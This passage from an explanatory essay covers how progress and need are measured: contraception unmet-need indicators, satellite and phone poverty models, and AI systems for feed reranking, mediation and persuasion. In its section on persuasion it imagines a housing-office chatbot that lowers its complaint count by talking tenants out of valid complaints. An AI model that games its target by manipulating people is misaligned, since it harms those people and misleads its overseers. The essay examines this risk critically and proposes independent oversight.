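A person who needs a ramp knows it better than the majority does, which suggests asking her. The European Union's yearly survey of living conditions asks people about medical care. Interviewers ask whether, at any time in the past 12 months, the person really needed a medical examination or treatment and didn't get it. If so, they ask for the main reason.

The statistical office Eurostat then decides which reasons count. Its main indicator includes people who said care was too expensive, too far away or had too long a waiting list. About 2.4% of people aged 16 and over gave one of these reasons in 2023. The figure leaves out those who were afraid of doctors, couldn't take time off work or wanted to see whether the problem would go away. Eurostat presumably wants to measure failures of the health system, which is reasonable, but a woman who loses a day's pay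 whenever she sees a doctor might well say cost kept her away.

The question also misses needs that the person doesn't know about. Sara Allin and colleagues (2010), writing about Canada, distinguish these unperceived needs from cases in which someone knows about a treatment and decides against it. A man with undetected high blood pressure will honestly say he has no unmet need, though a doctor would find one. A man who has been diagnosed and refuses the pills may have no unmet need. Deciding whether he does requires choosing between his judgment and his doctor's, and for contraception that choice has changed the figures greatly.

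### Unmet need for contraception

Many people who promoted family planning in poorer countries in the 1960s and 1970s wanted fewer births. Surveys had found many women who said they didn't want another child but weren't using contraception. In 1978 the demographer Charles Westoff called this an unmet need. In *Supply-Side Versus Demand-Side Unmet Need*, Senderowicz and Maloney (2022) describe how the idea helped hold together an alliance between feminists, who wanted women to control their own bodies, and supporters of population control, who wanted lower birth rates. If women already needed contraception, providing it would serve both aims.

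The standard measure of unmet need for contraception roughly counts women who could become pregnant, don't want a child in the next two years and aren't using contraception. The calculation uses 15 survey questions, but none is about whether a woman wants to use contraception or can get it. A woman who is unsure whether she wants a child soon is treated the same as one who says no. The measure also counts all married women as sexually active, so it can include someone whose husband works abroad for eleven months of the year.

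Organisations often take the figures to mean a lack of access. Marie Stopes International, a provider of contraception and abortion, used an earlier global estimate to claim that 214 million women wanted contraception but couldn't use it. Senderowicz and Maloney tested this interpretation with surveys from seven African countries, sorting women by the reasons they gave for not using a method. They counted cost, distance, lack of knowledge, religious prohibition and other people's opposition as barriers to access, and infrequent sex, fear of side effects and the woman's own opposition as lack of demand.

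On average, 17.7% of women in the seven countries had an unmet need by the standard definition, but only 2.6% reported a barrier to access. That figure was 1.3% under the strictest definition of access and 4.5% under a broad one that included fear of side effects. The exact numbers are uncertain, because many women gave only one reason and some gave none. But lack of demand was much more common than lack of access in every country, under every definition of access.

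Fear of side effects is the hardest reason to classify. A woman who has heard a false rumour that the pill causes infertility may need better information. But Senderowicz and Maloney cite research finding that women who gave health concerns as their reason were more likely than others to have used a modern method before, so many probably knew what they were refusing. In the 1990s, the economist Lant Pritchett made the same point by comparing religious objections to contraception with religious objections to pork. He thought it would be offensive to say that Jews have an unmet need for pork.

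Asking women directly gives a similar result. *Assessing the Suitability of Unmet Need as a Proxy for Access* (Senderowicz, Bullington and colleagues, 2023) used a 2018 survey of women in parts of Burkina Faso's capital and in a mostly rural area around the town of Nouna. Of the women with an unmet need by the standard definition, 67% did not want to use contraception and 61% had access to a broad range of affordable methods. The survey was not nationally representative, but earlier studies in Ghana and Kenya had also found that most women in this group had access.

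The standard measure also misses needs because it counts everyone who uses contraception as satisfied. *Prevalence of non-preferred family planning methods among reproductive-aged women in Burkina Faso* reports that 33% of 1,210 users would have used a different method if they could. Some said providers had refused to give them the method they wanted.

The Guttmacher Institute, an American research organisation, has long published global estimates of unmet need and now reports three measures side by side. Its 2024 figures cover 128 low- and middle-income countries.

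| Measure | Women who want to avoid pregnancy and who | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet need for modern methods | use no modern method | 214 million |
| Unmet need for any method | use no method at all | 139 million |
| Unmet demand | use no method, but intend to use one or are open to it | 78 million |

The difference between the first two figures is 75 million women who use traditional methods such as withdrawal. The third figure also leaves out 61 million women who use no method and say they never intend to use one. An AI system that switched from the first measure to the third between two reports would report a 64% fall in unmet need, even if no woman's situation had changed.

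Even measures of unmet demand for contraception don't record whether a woman has what she wants now. In *Person‐Centered Measurement*, Rothschild, Holt and colleagues (2025) propose that a measure is person-centred only if it records what a person says she wants, needs or values, and lets her define whether the outcome is good. One candidate is preference-aligned fertility management, for which interviewers ask a woman whether she wants to be using contraception now, whether she is using it, and whether her method is the one she wants. She counts as a success if she wants no contraception and uses none, or if she wants an implant and has one, but not if she uses the pill and wants an implant.

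This is clearly better for finding out whether women have what they want, but it doesn't replace other standards, and Rothschild and colleagues don't think it should. A woman may be satisfied with incompetent care because she has never had anything better. Rothschild and colleagues cite the share of girls who marry before 18 as a measure based on human rights, not on whether the girls mind. So a full set of measures would still include some judgments that the people concerned might reject.

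Researchers have not yet agreed on a replacement for the standard measure of unmet need. In *The State of Person‐Centered Measurement for Family Planning Need and Use*, Speizer, Sully and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 studies and found no consensus on how to put person-centred measurement into practice. Demographers also have a reason to keep the old measure, since it predicts unintended births fairly well across populations. Data for Impact's *Unmet need for family planning* mentions proposals to rename it "potential demand" or "utilization gap". A new name wouldn't change the calculation, but it might stop people from assuming that every woman counted wants contraception and can't get it.

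### Estimating poverty from satellites and phones

All these measures require surveys, which are slow and expensive. The 2025 edition of the poverty index still used a survey from 2014 for China. Researchers have therefore trained models to estimate poverty from existing data. They train a model on satellite images of villages where a survey has measured wealth, so that it can predict wealth from features such as roads and roofing materials. They then apply the model to places without a survey.

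Neal Jean and colleagues (2016) tried this in five African countries and explained 55% to 75% of the variation between places in average household assets, but only 37% to 55% of the variation in household consumption. Christopher Yeh and colleagues (2020) used data on about 20,000 African villages and explained around 70% of the variation in wealth, even in countries left out of their model's training data.

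Researchers can estimate individuals' wealth from phone records. In Rwanda, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues (2015) surveyed 856 phone users and trained a model to predict their wealth from data such as when they called and how many people they spoke to. The predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with individuals' survey answers. District averages matched a separate government survey much more closely, with a correlation of about 0.92.

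Togo's government used a similar method during the pandemic to decide who should get emergency cash. Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) found that it wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer eligible people than the regional options the government had considered. But it would have wrongly excluded 9% to 35% more than a full register of households, which Togo didn't have. It also couldn't reach people without phones, who tend to be poorer than average.

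A more serious problem for measuring progress is that such models are much better at telling rich places from poor ones than at detecting change. Aiken and colleagues (2023) tested this with a randomised trial of cash payments in Togo. Surveys showed that people who got the money had more secure access to food and better mental health, and rated their own economic position higher. Estimates from phone records did not show similar improvements. The researchers think this is because everyone in the trial was already fairly poor, and their phone use probably reflected little of the short-term change in their lives. An AI system that relied on these estimates could have wrongly reported that the programme had failed.

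Satellite models do somewhat better over longer periods, and Yeh and colleagues used them to explain up to about half of the variation in how the wealth of whole districts changed. But the models also tend to pull estimates towards the average, which makes the poorest places look less poor than they are. Better models and newer images may reduce these errors.

AI systems won't settle what counts as poverty, because they learn that from their training data. If surveyors record a household's possessions but not whether the wife is allowed to spend money, the model will learn to estimate possessions. Satellite images also can't show whether a woman without contraception wants it.

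### Who gets to interpret a need?

The political philosopher Nancy Fraser argues that defining need is part of a political struggle. In *Struggle over Needs* (1989), she points out that people agree about needs mainly when they describe them generally. Nearly everyone accepts that homeless people in a cold climate need shelter, but they disagree about whether this means a bed in a hostel or a permanent home, and whether the government should build homes, subsidise rents or leave it to the market. Someone who measures need by counting hostel beds has already taken a position in this dispute.

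According to Fraser, people struggle over whether a need is a public matter, then over what would meet it, and finally over getting it met. Her main example is violence against wives, which most Americans treated as a private matter until the 1970s. Feminists gave it a name, argued that it came from women's subordination, and opened shelters. There, women who had escaped violence helped others, and many began to see themselves as activists. When local governments began to fund the shelters, professional social workers arrived, treated the women as clients and focused more on therapy. Discussions of self-esteem replaced discussions of men's power and women's low wages.

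An official could have measured progress throughout this period by counting the women who received help. The count would have risen, and the help surely made many women safer. But the count would not have measured the women's loss of influence over what "help" meant.

The best reply from defenders of universal needs is that people require certain things before they can join this struggle. A woman who is starving, or whose husband won't let her leave the house, can't take part in a debate about what she needs. Health and some degree of autonomy are therefore conditions for interpreting needs, not just one more interpretation. Fraser's own position seems to depend on something like this, since she wants interpretations of need to come from discussion that is as equal and inclusive as possible. Doyal and Gough agree that the means of meeting a need vary between cultures, and they want experts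 to work with the people who have the need, because those people know things about it that experts don't.

The reply works well for hunger and physical safety, but less well as measures become more specific. In *A Theory of Human Need*, a review of Doyal and Gough's book, the philosopher Kate Soper argues that a theory that mentions only very general needs will offend hardly anyone but gives policymakers little guidance, and that it becomes both more useful and more disputed when it specifies what would meet those needs. Doyal and Gough's intermediate needs are meant to fall between these levels. "Protective housing", for example, rules out a cold and leaking flat, but doesn't settle whether a hostel is enough for a woman who has left a violent husband.

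An AI system could measure whether a woman living in a hostel is safe and has enough to eat by a standard that almost anyone would accept. To find out whether the hostel meets her need for a home, it would have to learn what she and women in her position think a home is for. If the city's database records counselling sessions but not affordable flats, the system will report that her needs are met once the city has hired enough counsellors, even if she still can't afford a flat.

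## What happens when AI systems are built to reduce conflict?

A misleading count does more harm if an AI system also acts on it, for example by choosing what people read or how an office answers their complaints. Researchers have built systems intended to reduce hostility or disagreement, and some researchers at Google DeepMind have argued that managing conflict should be a central aim of AI safety.

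### Living together without agreeing

In AI research, "alignment" means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, object that much of this work assumes rational people would agree on a single ethics if they had enough time and information. They doubt this because some disagreements seem to persist however educated, well informed and free people are. They would rather treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together anyway. Their model of progress comes from the pragmatist philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared progress to sewing a huge quilt out of many different pieces.

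*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, discusses an example of what they have in mind. In 2017, after more than a century of struggle, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person. Local Māori regard the river as an ancestor, and the law recognises it as a living whole without claiming that it is conscious. Two legal traditions could therefore govern the river together without agreeing on what a river is.

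Leibo and colleagues ask less of a settlement than Kitcher, who wants an outcome that everyone can tolerate. They note that a society can be stable when many people only behave as if they accept its rules, because they respect the courts, profit from the arrangement or fear punishment. One of their examples is the federal enforcement of school desegregation after the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Their account is realistic, but school segregation had also been stable for decades, partly because people feared punishment.

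The researchers propose four design principles for AI systems. Contextual grounding means giving a system enough information about its setting to, for example, tell a joke to a comedy writer but not in a technical support chat. Community customisation lets different communities shape the rules of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. Continual adaptation means that a system keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval, which the researchers call sanctioning. Polycentric governance divides decisions about AI behaviour among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

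None of these principles comes with a measure. Continual adaptation comes closest, because disapproval is recorded in low ratings, bans and complaints, but those records have the same gaps as any other record of complaints. Leibo and colleagues also say that the real danger arises when courts, legislatures and habits of compromise fail to contain a dispute. This suggests an indicator that they don't propose, the share of serious disputes that end without violence or threats. It would be more informative than a count of disputes, though a court that always sided with landlords would still score well.

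Developers commonly train AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' answers or on a written list of principles. In *Reversing the logic of generative AI alignment*, Papyshev (2025) thinks both methods start too far from the effects of AI. He wants developers to study recorded cases in which AI systems caused harm and to derive their principles from those cases. The OECD alone has collected more than 15,000 such incidents.

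His example is software that removes harmful posts from a website. Its developers would look at the abuse it missed and the harmless posts it removed, find the recurring mistakes and correct them, without starting from a theory of free speech. This is a clear case of progress away from problems, and the method should work fairly well for frequent, visible mistakes. It works less well for harms that nobody reports, such as the removal of a post whose writer never finds out. Developers also can't learn from a harm until somebody has suffered it, which is a serious drawback if the harm could be very large.

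### Feeds with less hostility

Social media companies use algorithms to decide which posts people see first, so researchers can test whether a different order makes people less hostile. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran such a test on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They wanted to change affective polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing party and its supporters. This differs from disagreement about policy, since two people can disagree about taxes and still like each other.

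In the experiment reported in the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and general distrust, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

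The study lasted ten days, and the researchers did not change any feeds for the first three. For the next seven, they moved flagged posts far down the feeds of one group and added flagged posts to the feeds of another. They compared each group with its own control group. The 1,256 people who finished the study were all Democrats or Republicans.

Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change is about as large as three years of the recent rise in American partisan hostility. People who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness while reading, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

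This is good evidence that the order of a feed affects how people feel about their opponents, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 4.1 degrees for the group that saw fewer flagged posts. The researchers took the final measurement only a day after the experiment ended, so it doesn't show how long the warmth lasted.

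The experiment measured hostile posts and reported warmth. It did not settle any dispute between the parties, and wasn't designed to. A Democrat and a Republican who disagreed about abortion at the start could be two degrees friendlier at the end and disagree just as much.

The software can also push down posts that a society needs to hear. Suppose an abolitionist in 1855 could post on X that the slaveholders' party is wicked, that nobody should compromise with it, that she would never have one of its members to dinner, and that its supporters can't be trusted. Her post would probably count as partisan hostility, opposition to cooperation, social distance and distrust, which is enough for a flag. If open contention helps to correct the moral judgment of powerful people, hiding her post makes readers calmer but slows that correction. Piccardi and colleagues are trying to protect democracy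 from real threats, and many flagged posts surely deserve to be further down. But the score measures only the attitude a post expresses toward opponents, not whether the writer's complaint is warranted.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a later, larger study, tested whether such effects last. Around the same election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that could change their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months. The researchers compared the platforms' usual ranking with five alternatives, three of which they chose through a competition. One alternative moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down. Another added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views.

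On average, the five alternatives reduced the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by about 1.5 degrees. The effect is small, but the estimates for all five were in the same direction. People's general trust in others also rose by 1.7 points out of 100. But the researchers found no significant change in empathy for the other side or in support for partisan violence, which matter more for whether people can live together. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

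The gap is a slightly odd target because it can shrink without anyone liking the other party more. Someone who rates her own party at 80 and the other at 20 has a gap of 60. If her rating of her own party falls to 70, the gap shrinks to 50. In the experiment, part of the reduction came from people warming to the other party and part from people cooling towards their own. Whether the cooling is progress depends on whether their party had earned their loyalty.

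Stray and colleagues think a platform could achieve more by changing the feed for everyone. Their extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and it gave politicians and journalists no reason to write differently. Their claim is plausible, but nobody can test it without a platform's cooperation. They also say they want to make conflict less destructive, not eliminate it. The new feeds made no clear difference on the survey questions about violence and empathy, which fit that aim better than the gap in warmth does.

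Feeds can also change people's political opinions without changing how much they dislike each other. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people use X more and made their political opinions more conservative. According to Stray and colleagues, the same experiment found no change in affective polarisation. An AI system that monitored only hostility between the parties would therefore have missed the shift in opinions.

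### Finding a statement that everyone can accept

Google DeepMind researchers had earlier built an AI mediator to help people resolve disagreements, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Leibo and colleagues reject a similar assumption.

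In the experiments, people in Britain were put in groups of about five, and each person wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system used those predicted rankings to simulate an election and choose a winner. The participants then criticised the winning statement, and the system produced a revised one. The researchers had trained the system to maximise endorsement, meaning how strongly group members would approve of the statement.

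It did this well for its time. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, although the mediators were not professionals. More importantly, the groups became less divided. Agreement, measured as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, rose by about eight points on average. A group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60, so this is roughly what would happen if one person joined the majority in one of every five discussions and nobody else moved. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

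People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge, so exposure to other views doesn't explain the result. When human mediators wrote the preferred statement, views seemed to converge similarly, which suggests that mediation mattered more than any special property of the AI. The researchers also checked whether the system ignored minorities. On average, 29% of a divided group held the minority view, and that view had a weight of about 36% in the revised statements. Even so, people moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

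The researchers then recruited 200 people representative of the British population for an online citizens' assembly. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

These figures measure endorsement of a text and agreement with a position. The groups had no power to decide anything, so no prisoners were released and no asylum rules changed as a result. By Kitcher's standard, the groups also had the wrong members for some questions, because a representative sample of British residents would include very few prisoners or asylum seekers. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. High endorsement can therefore mean either that people have resolved their dispute or only that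 they accept the same description of it.

Later work has mostly concerned what such a system might miss. Members of the original team warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) that maximising endorsement in a very large group could produce short, bland statements. A thousand tenants and landlords might all endorse "everyone deserves a decent home" without getting any broken boilers repaired. The team suggests splitting 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and then combining the results in stages, so that people can check the statements at every stage.

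The participants in the original experiments also never talked to each other. This may have helped them to be honest, but Tessler and colleagues accept that it gave participants little chance to build trust or empathy, and that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice without that trust. Volpe raises a more basic objection in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), arguing that a system designed to produce consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not want discussions steered towards consensus as their goal.

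Some people may not want an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, though the survey didn't test how good an AI facilitator would be. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save a lot of time, but an agreement that two representatives reach without the people they represent is at best a prediction that those people would accept it.

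### Persuading people instead of helping them

Participants who used the Habermas Machine changed their minds after reading AI-written text. The researchers looked for signs that biased statements had caused the shifts and found none. But a system with a different goal could change people's minds on purpose. If it were scored on how few people are unhappy, it could improve its score by solving people's problems or by persuading them that they have none.

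Suppose a city's housing office uses an AI system to minimise the number of open complaints about cold flats. The office receives 1,000 complaints and has £150,000 for repairs, which cost £300 each. It can repair 500 flats, which leaves 500 complaints open. If the system first chats with every tenant and persuades 200 of them to withdraw their complaints, the office can then repair 500 of the remaining 800 flats, which leaves 300 complaints open. That is 40% fewer open complaints with the same number of repairs. The 200 tenants who withdrew are still cold, but they no longer appear in the records.

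If developers train an AI system to get complaints closed, training will reinforce whatever replies tend to come before people withdraw their complaints, including misleading ones, even if nobody tells the system to mislead. Beijing's hotline gave officials a similar incentive to press callers for favourable answers, but an AI system could press far more people in a day than an official can.

AI systems are persuasive enough to make this a serious risk. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the British policy questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their typed conversations, which typically lasted about 14 minutes, moved people's agreement 8.3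 points more on a 100-point scale than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Among people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to how much information AI can supply quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

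An experiment on persuasion in everyday use had a very different result. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by an estimated one percentage point, and the true effect on that question could easily be zero. Openly arguing against people's views in a single conversation moved it by 21 points.

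The hidden arguments had little effect, largely because many people never heard them. In the first five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had a conversation in which basic income came up. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to prompt more of these conversations, but by the end 40% still hadn't had one. Velez and colleagues conclude that ordinary experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots, because in real life a chatbot can't make people discuss a policy.

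Both studies found that AI is very persuasive once a person is discussing the subject with it. They differ on how often people would have such discussions, a limit that mostly disappears when the AI handles complaints. A tenant who writes to the housing office about her cold flat has already raised the subject, and she has to keep talking to the office to get a repair. The findings of Velez and colleagues are therefore reassuring about a chatbot that tries to make a whole city more content with its housing, but much less so about one that answers the city's complaints.

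Neither study tested complaints, and a shivering tenant will be harder to persuade than a voter who has hardly thought about basic income. But a chatbot could agree that her flat is cold and still convince her that the landlord has no duty to fix it, or that most people live at 16 degrees. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. If the same is true of complaints, the tenants who withdraw them will often be those who know least about their rights.

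Some complaints ought to end in persuasion. A tenant who thinks her rent has doubled because she misread a letter needs an explanation, and her complaint wasn't warranted in Kitcher's sense. The office can't use withdrawals to distinguish her from a tenant who gave up a good complaint, since both cases close. It could tell them apart by having someone with no interest in the outcome explain each tenant's rights and ask whether she still wants to withdraw.

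Leibo and colleagues consider what would happen if AI systems could manipulate the feedback they learn from. They propose spreading feedback across many independent bodies, so that no system controls all of it. They don't explain in detail how to do this, but the idea suits the housing office. The chatbot could record complaints and arrange repairs, while a tenants' association or an ombudsman decided when to close each case.

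The office could also limit how much the chatbot writes. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI system to replies of human length at human speed, it lost its advantage and did only as well as elite debaters who had received extra coaching. That would help, but a tenant complaining of a cold flat would still be arguing with a chatbot that could match an elite debater. So the ombudsman would need to inspect a random sample of the flats whose tenants had withdrawn their complaints, as well as those the office said it had repaired.

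## Does choosing what counts as a problem bring contested values back?

An ombudsman inspecting a cold flat knows what to look for because the tenant and the housing office agree that the dispute is about heating. People often disagree about what a dispute is about. Teenage pregnancy, which Roth used to distinguish ending a trouble from resolving a problem, also shows how one name can cover several problems. Most people would like fewer teenage pregnancies, but for different reasons, and those reasons determine what an AI system ought to count.

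### Three definitions of one problem

Some people, including many religious conservatives, think the problem with teenage pregnancy is that unmarried teenagers have sex. Many public health officials would say the problem is that girls become pregnant unintentionally and then lose their schooling and much of their control over their lives. Others think the main problem is the poverty and contempt that young mothers face. On this view, a 19-year-old with a baby, a decent flat, childcare and a place at college may not have a problem that anyone else needs to solve.

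These definitions require different data. To measure sex outside marriage, an AI system would need surveys about when people first have sex and records of births to unmarried teenagers. To measure loss of control, it would need to know which pregnancies were unintended and which girls left school because of them. To measure hardship among young mothers, it would need data on their incomes, housing and health, and it could report the problem as fully solved even if the number of pregnancies had not fallen.

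A remedy can also work under one definition of the problem and do harm under another. If every pregnant 16-year-old married the baby's father before the birth, births outside marriage at that age would fall to zero, but many of the girls would have even less control over their lives.

Two obvious measures of teenage births in the United States moved in opposite directions between 1960 and 1994. According to the National Center for Health Statistics, births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 19 fell from about 89 to about 58, while births per 1,000 unmarried women of that age rose from about 15 to about 46. With correct arithmetic, an analyst worried about early motherhood could have reported that the problem had shrunk by a third, and one worried about sex outside marriage that it had tripled.

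Facts can sometimes make one definition of a problem less plausible. Joseph Hotz, Susan McElroy and Seth Sanders compared teenage mothers with teenagers who had miscarried, and reported in 2005 that early motherhood did much less lasting economic harm than people had assumed. Many of the mothers would probably have been poor anyway. This is a good reason to pay more attention to poverty and less to the number of births for people who object to teenage pregnancy because they think it harms girls' prospects, but not for people who object to teenagers having sex.

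### When the functions of morality conflict

Kitcher thinks morality has acquired several functions, and that they can conflict. His theory seems to let us choose between definitions of a problem by asking what morality is for and counting the failures to achieve it, but O'Connor and colleagues argue that his account of progress works well only when these functions don't conflict. When helping talented people to flourish makes a society less equal, for example, the idea of moving away from problems doesn't determine which problem matters more.

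Kitcher fills this gap with what he calls a normative stance, which includes a view of the good life and a method of deliberation. The stance gives priority to the original function of remedying altruism failures. He draws conclusions from it about matters as specific as the size of the human population, the distribution of educational opportunities and some cases of abortion.

Choosing a measure of progress means taking a side in the conflict between the two functions. Suppose a city can spend its last £100,000 on school breakfasts for 500 hungry children or on training for 20 gifted young musicians. An AI system that measures progress by unmet need will rank the breakfasts far higher, but one that measures how far people develop their abilities might rank the training higher.

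O'Connor and colleagues accept that Kitcher can pick out his stance by requiring coherence and continuity with the morality people already have, but they deny that meeting these requirements justifies it. Coherence is easy to achieve, since many harsh and simple moral codes are coherent and hardly anyone would want to live under them. Continuity excludes a lot, but mainly because people have to start from the morality they have, and that is no reason for the morality they develop next to resemble it.

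O'Connor and colleagues test the point on Kitcher's own examples of progress, such as the end of slavery. They think people would call abolition progress even if it had made morality less coherent overall, because it fits values that people hold very firmly. Abolition broke sharply with much of existing practice, and greater moral coherence is not the reason people call it progress.

They also question whether Kitcher has identified the original function correctly. Early humans could have gained a great deal by cooperating out of self-interest, without any altruism, so the original function may have been to promote social coordination in general. They complain that Kitcher stretches the idea of an altruism failure to cover nearly any lapse in cooperation, at one point including a person's failure to develop her own talents. An investigator who used the original function to decide what to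 count would first need to know which account is right, and the evidence about early humans is far too thin to establish that.

This criticism succeeds against any attempt to derive today's priorities from prehistory. It is weaker against Kitcher's view that people have to deliberate about such conflicts, because that view doesn't depend on how morality began. He describes philosophers as midwives who propose a stance and invite others to join the conversation. O'Connor and colleagues reply that an invitation isn't a justification. They are right, so whether the stance is justified depends largely on what happens in the conversation.

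### Whose problems does a society learn to solve?

Jaeggi tries not to rank functions at all. If progress lies in how a society changes, an investigator might be able to recognise it without first deciding which outcomes are good. Several philosophers and sociologists discussed this idea in a 2025 debate on her book, and most doubted that it works.

Fuerstein argues that nothing in the process itself distinguishes the problems of the oppressed from those of their oppressors. Supporters of Donald Trump or of Germany's far-right AfD can say they have learned from experience that large-scale immigration was a failed experiment and that tight restrictions are the solution. Fuerstein thinks they are dangerously wrong, but he bases this on his beliefs about the effects of immigration and about what is morally right. Similarly, the growth of women's rights in the twentieth century looks like learning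 to people who already believe women were entitled to those rights.

Sauer gives a more extreme case, the January 1942 meeting at Wannsee where senior Nazi officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. They drew on experience to deal with what they regarded as a problem, so Sauer concludes that learning to solve problems better is not enough for moral progress. He thinks it isn't necessary either. When a government lets same-sex couples marry, it opens an existing institution to more people, and their lives improve whether or not anyone has become better at solving problems.

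Jaeggi has an answer to the Wannsee case. For her, solving a problem properly takes more than getting something to work again. The society must also become more open to experience and correct its self-deceptions. The Nazis did the opposite, since they silenced or killed anyone who could have shown them that Jews were not a problem. This seems right about the Nazis. But to call a belief a self-deception, an investigator needs some idea of what is true, and people in moral disputes often disagree about that.

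Some disagreements would also remain even if everyone were completely honest about the facts. Fuerstein points out that a person can accept that traditional gender roles are not natural and still think people live better with them. Someone else can think the roles are partly natural and still want to change them. Neither has to deny any facts, so accusing one of them of being closed to experience doesn't settle their dispute.

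The sociologist Peter Wagner adds that judging a process may be just as difficult as judging an outcome. He applies Jaeggi's criteria to the welfare states that western European countries built after the Second World War. They eased a dangerous conflict between workers and elites through cooperation, higher wages and social security, which looks like a society learning from a crisis. But this solution also relied on using far more natural resources and dominating other parts of the world, and it left an ecological problem that is very hard to solve. Whether it was progress depends on which problem an investigator considers and whether she judges the results as of 1970 or today.

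Wagner would rather judge outcomes directly. He thinks people can say that a society has become less unequal or that fewer of its members go hungry, and he sees famine and civil war as plain failures. He also doubts that solving problems and pursuing goals are alternatives. For example, European governments responded to climate change by setting a date for reaching net zero carbon emissions, so an AI system that tracked their progress on this problem would be measuring the distance to a goal.

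Sebastian Suttner focuses on what people do when they use words like "progress" and "crisis". Europeans long described colonised peoples as backward, which made inequality look like a delay that time would put right. Calling something a "crisis", by contrast, treats everyone as affected. A report on a town's "housing crisis" might count both a family living in a van and a homeowner who dislikes the view of the van among those affected. Suttner concludes that any account of progress favours some people over others, and that its defenders should explain why the inequalities it involves are better than the alternatives.

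"Norm Smuggling", the title of Katie Ebner-Landy's New Left Review essay on Jaeggi, is a good name for the general suspicion that an apparently neutral account contains hidden values. Jaeggi can fairly say that she hides nothing. As Ebner-Landy explains, Jaeggi regards progress as an "ethically thick" concept, meaning that anyone who uses it both describes and judges. Likewise, to call a painting "kitsch" is to describe how it looks and to judge it bad.

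This answers the charge of smuggling in contested values, but it doesn't help much with measurement. People can agree on the facts of a social change and disagree about whether it is progressive, just as they can agree about every brushstroke in a painting and disagree about whether it is kitsch. An AI system that labelled social changes as progressive would therefore have to take its judgments from somebody.

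Wiersma argues in *Progress, Objectivism, and Philosophy of History* that Jaeggi's theory of progress faces a dilemma. Wiersma thinks the theory can avoid the familiar complaint that theories of progress treat one way of life as superior to others, because it is about form. But Jaeggi still has to explain what makes a procedure for solving second-order problems successful, and Wiersma argues that she must either commit to a kind of objectivism or read history as progressive.

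Both choices would disappoint anyone who hoped that counting problems would be less controversial than measuring distance from an ideal. Objectivism, if it means that some standards are correct whatever anyone thinks of them, brings back the independent moral truths that pragmatists wanted to do without. A progressive reading of history would assume that later arrangements tend to improve on earlier ones, which is what the measurements were supposed to test.

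### How far the replies go

Roth answers this kind of objection with holism, the view that people can question any of their values but not all at once. When they investigate teenage pregnancy, they can take the value of girls' health and education for granted while they ask whether chastity matters as much as their grandparents thought. Later they can rely on other values to ask what education is for. Similarly, scientists trust a thermometer when they test a theory about gases, and check the thermometer another day.

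If Roth is right, nobody needs a neutral starting point to criticise a value. But holism doesn't determine which values people should hold steady. A conservative can hold chastity steady and conclude that schools expose girls to too much temptation. If he and the health officials never talk, both may revise their beliefs carefully for decades and still count different things as problems.

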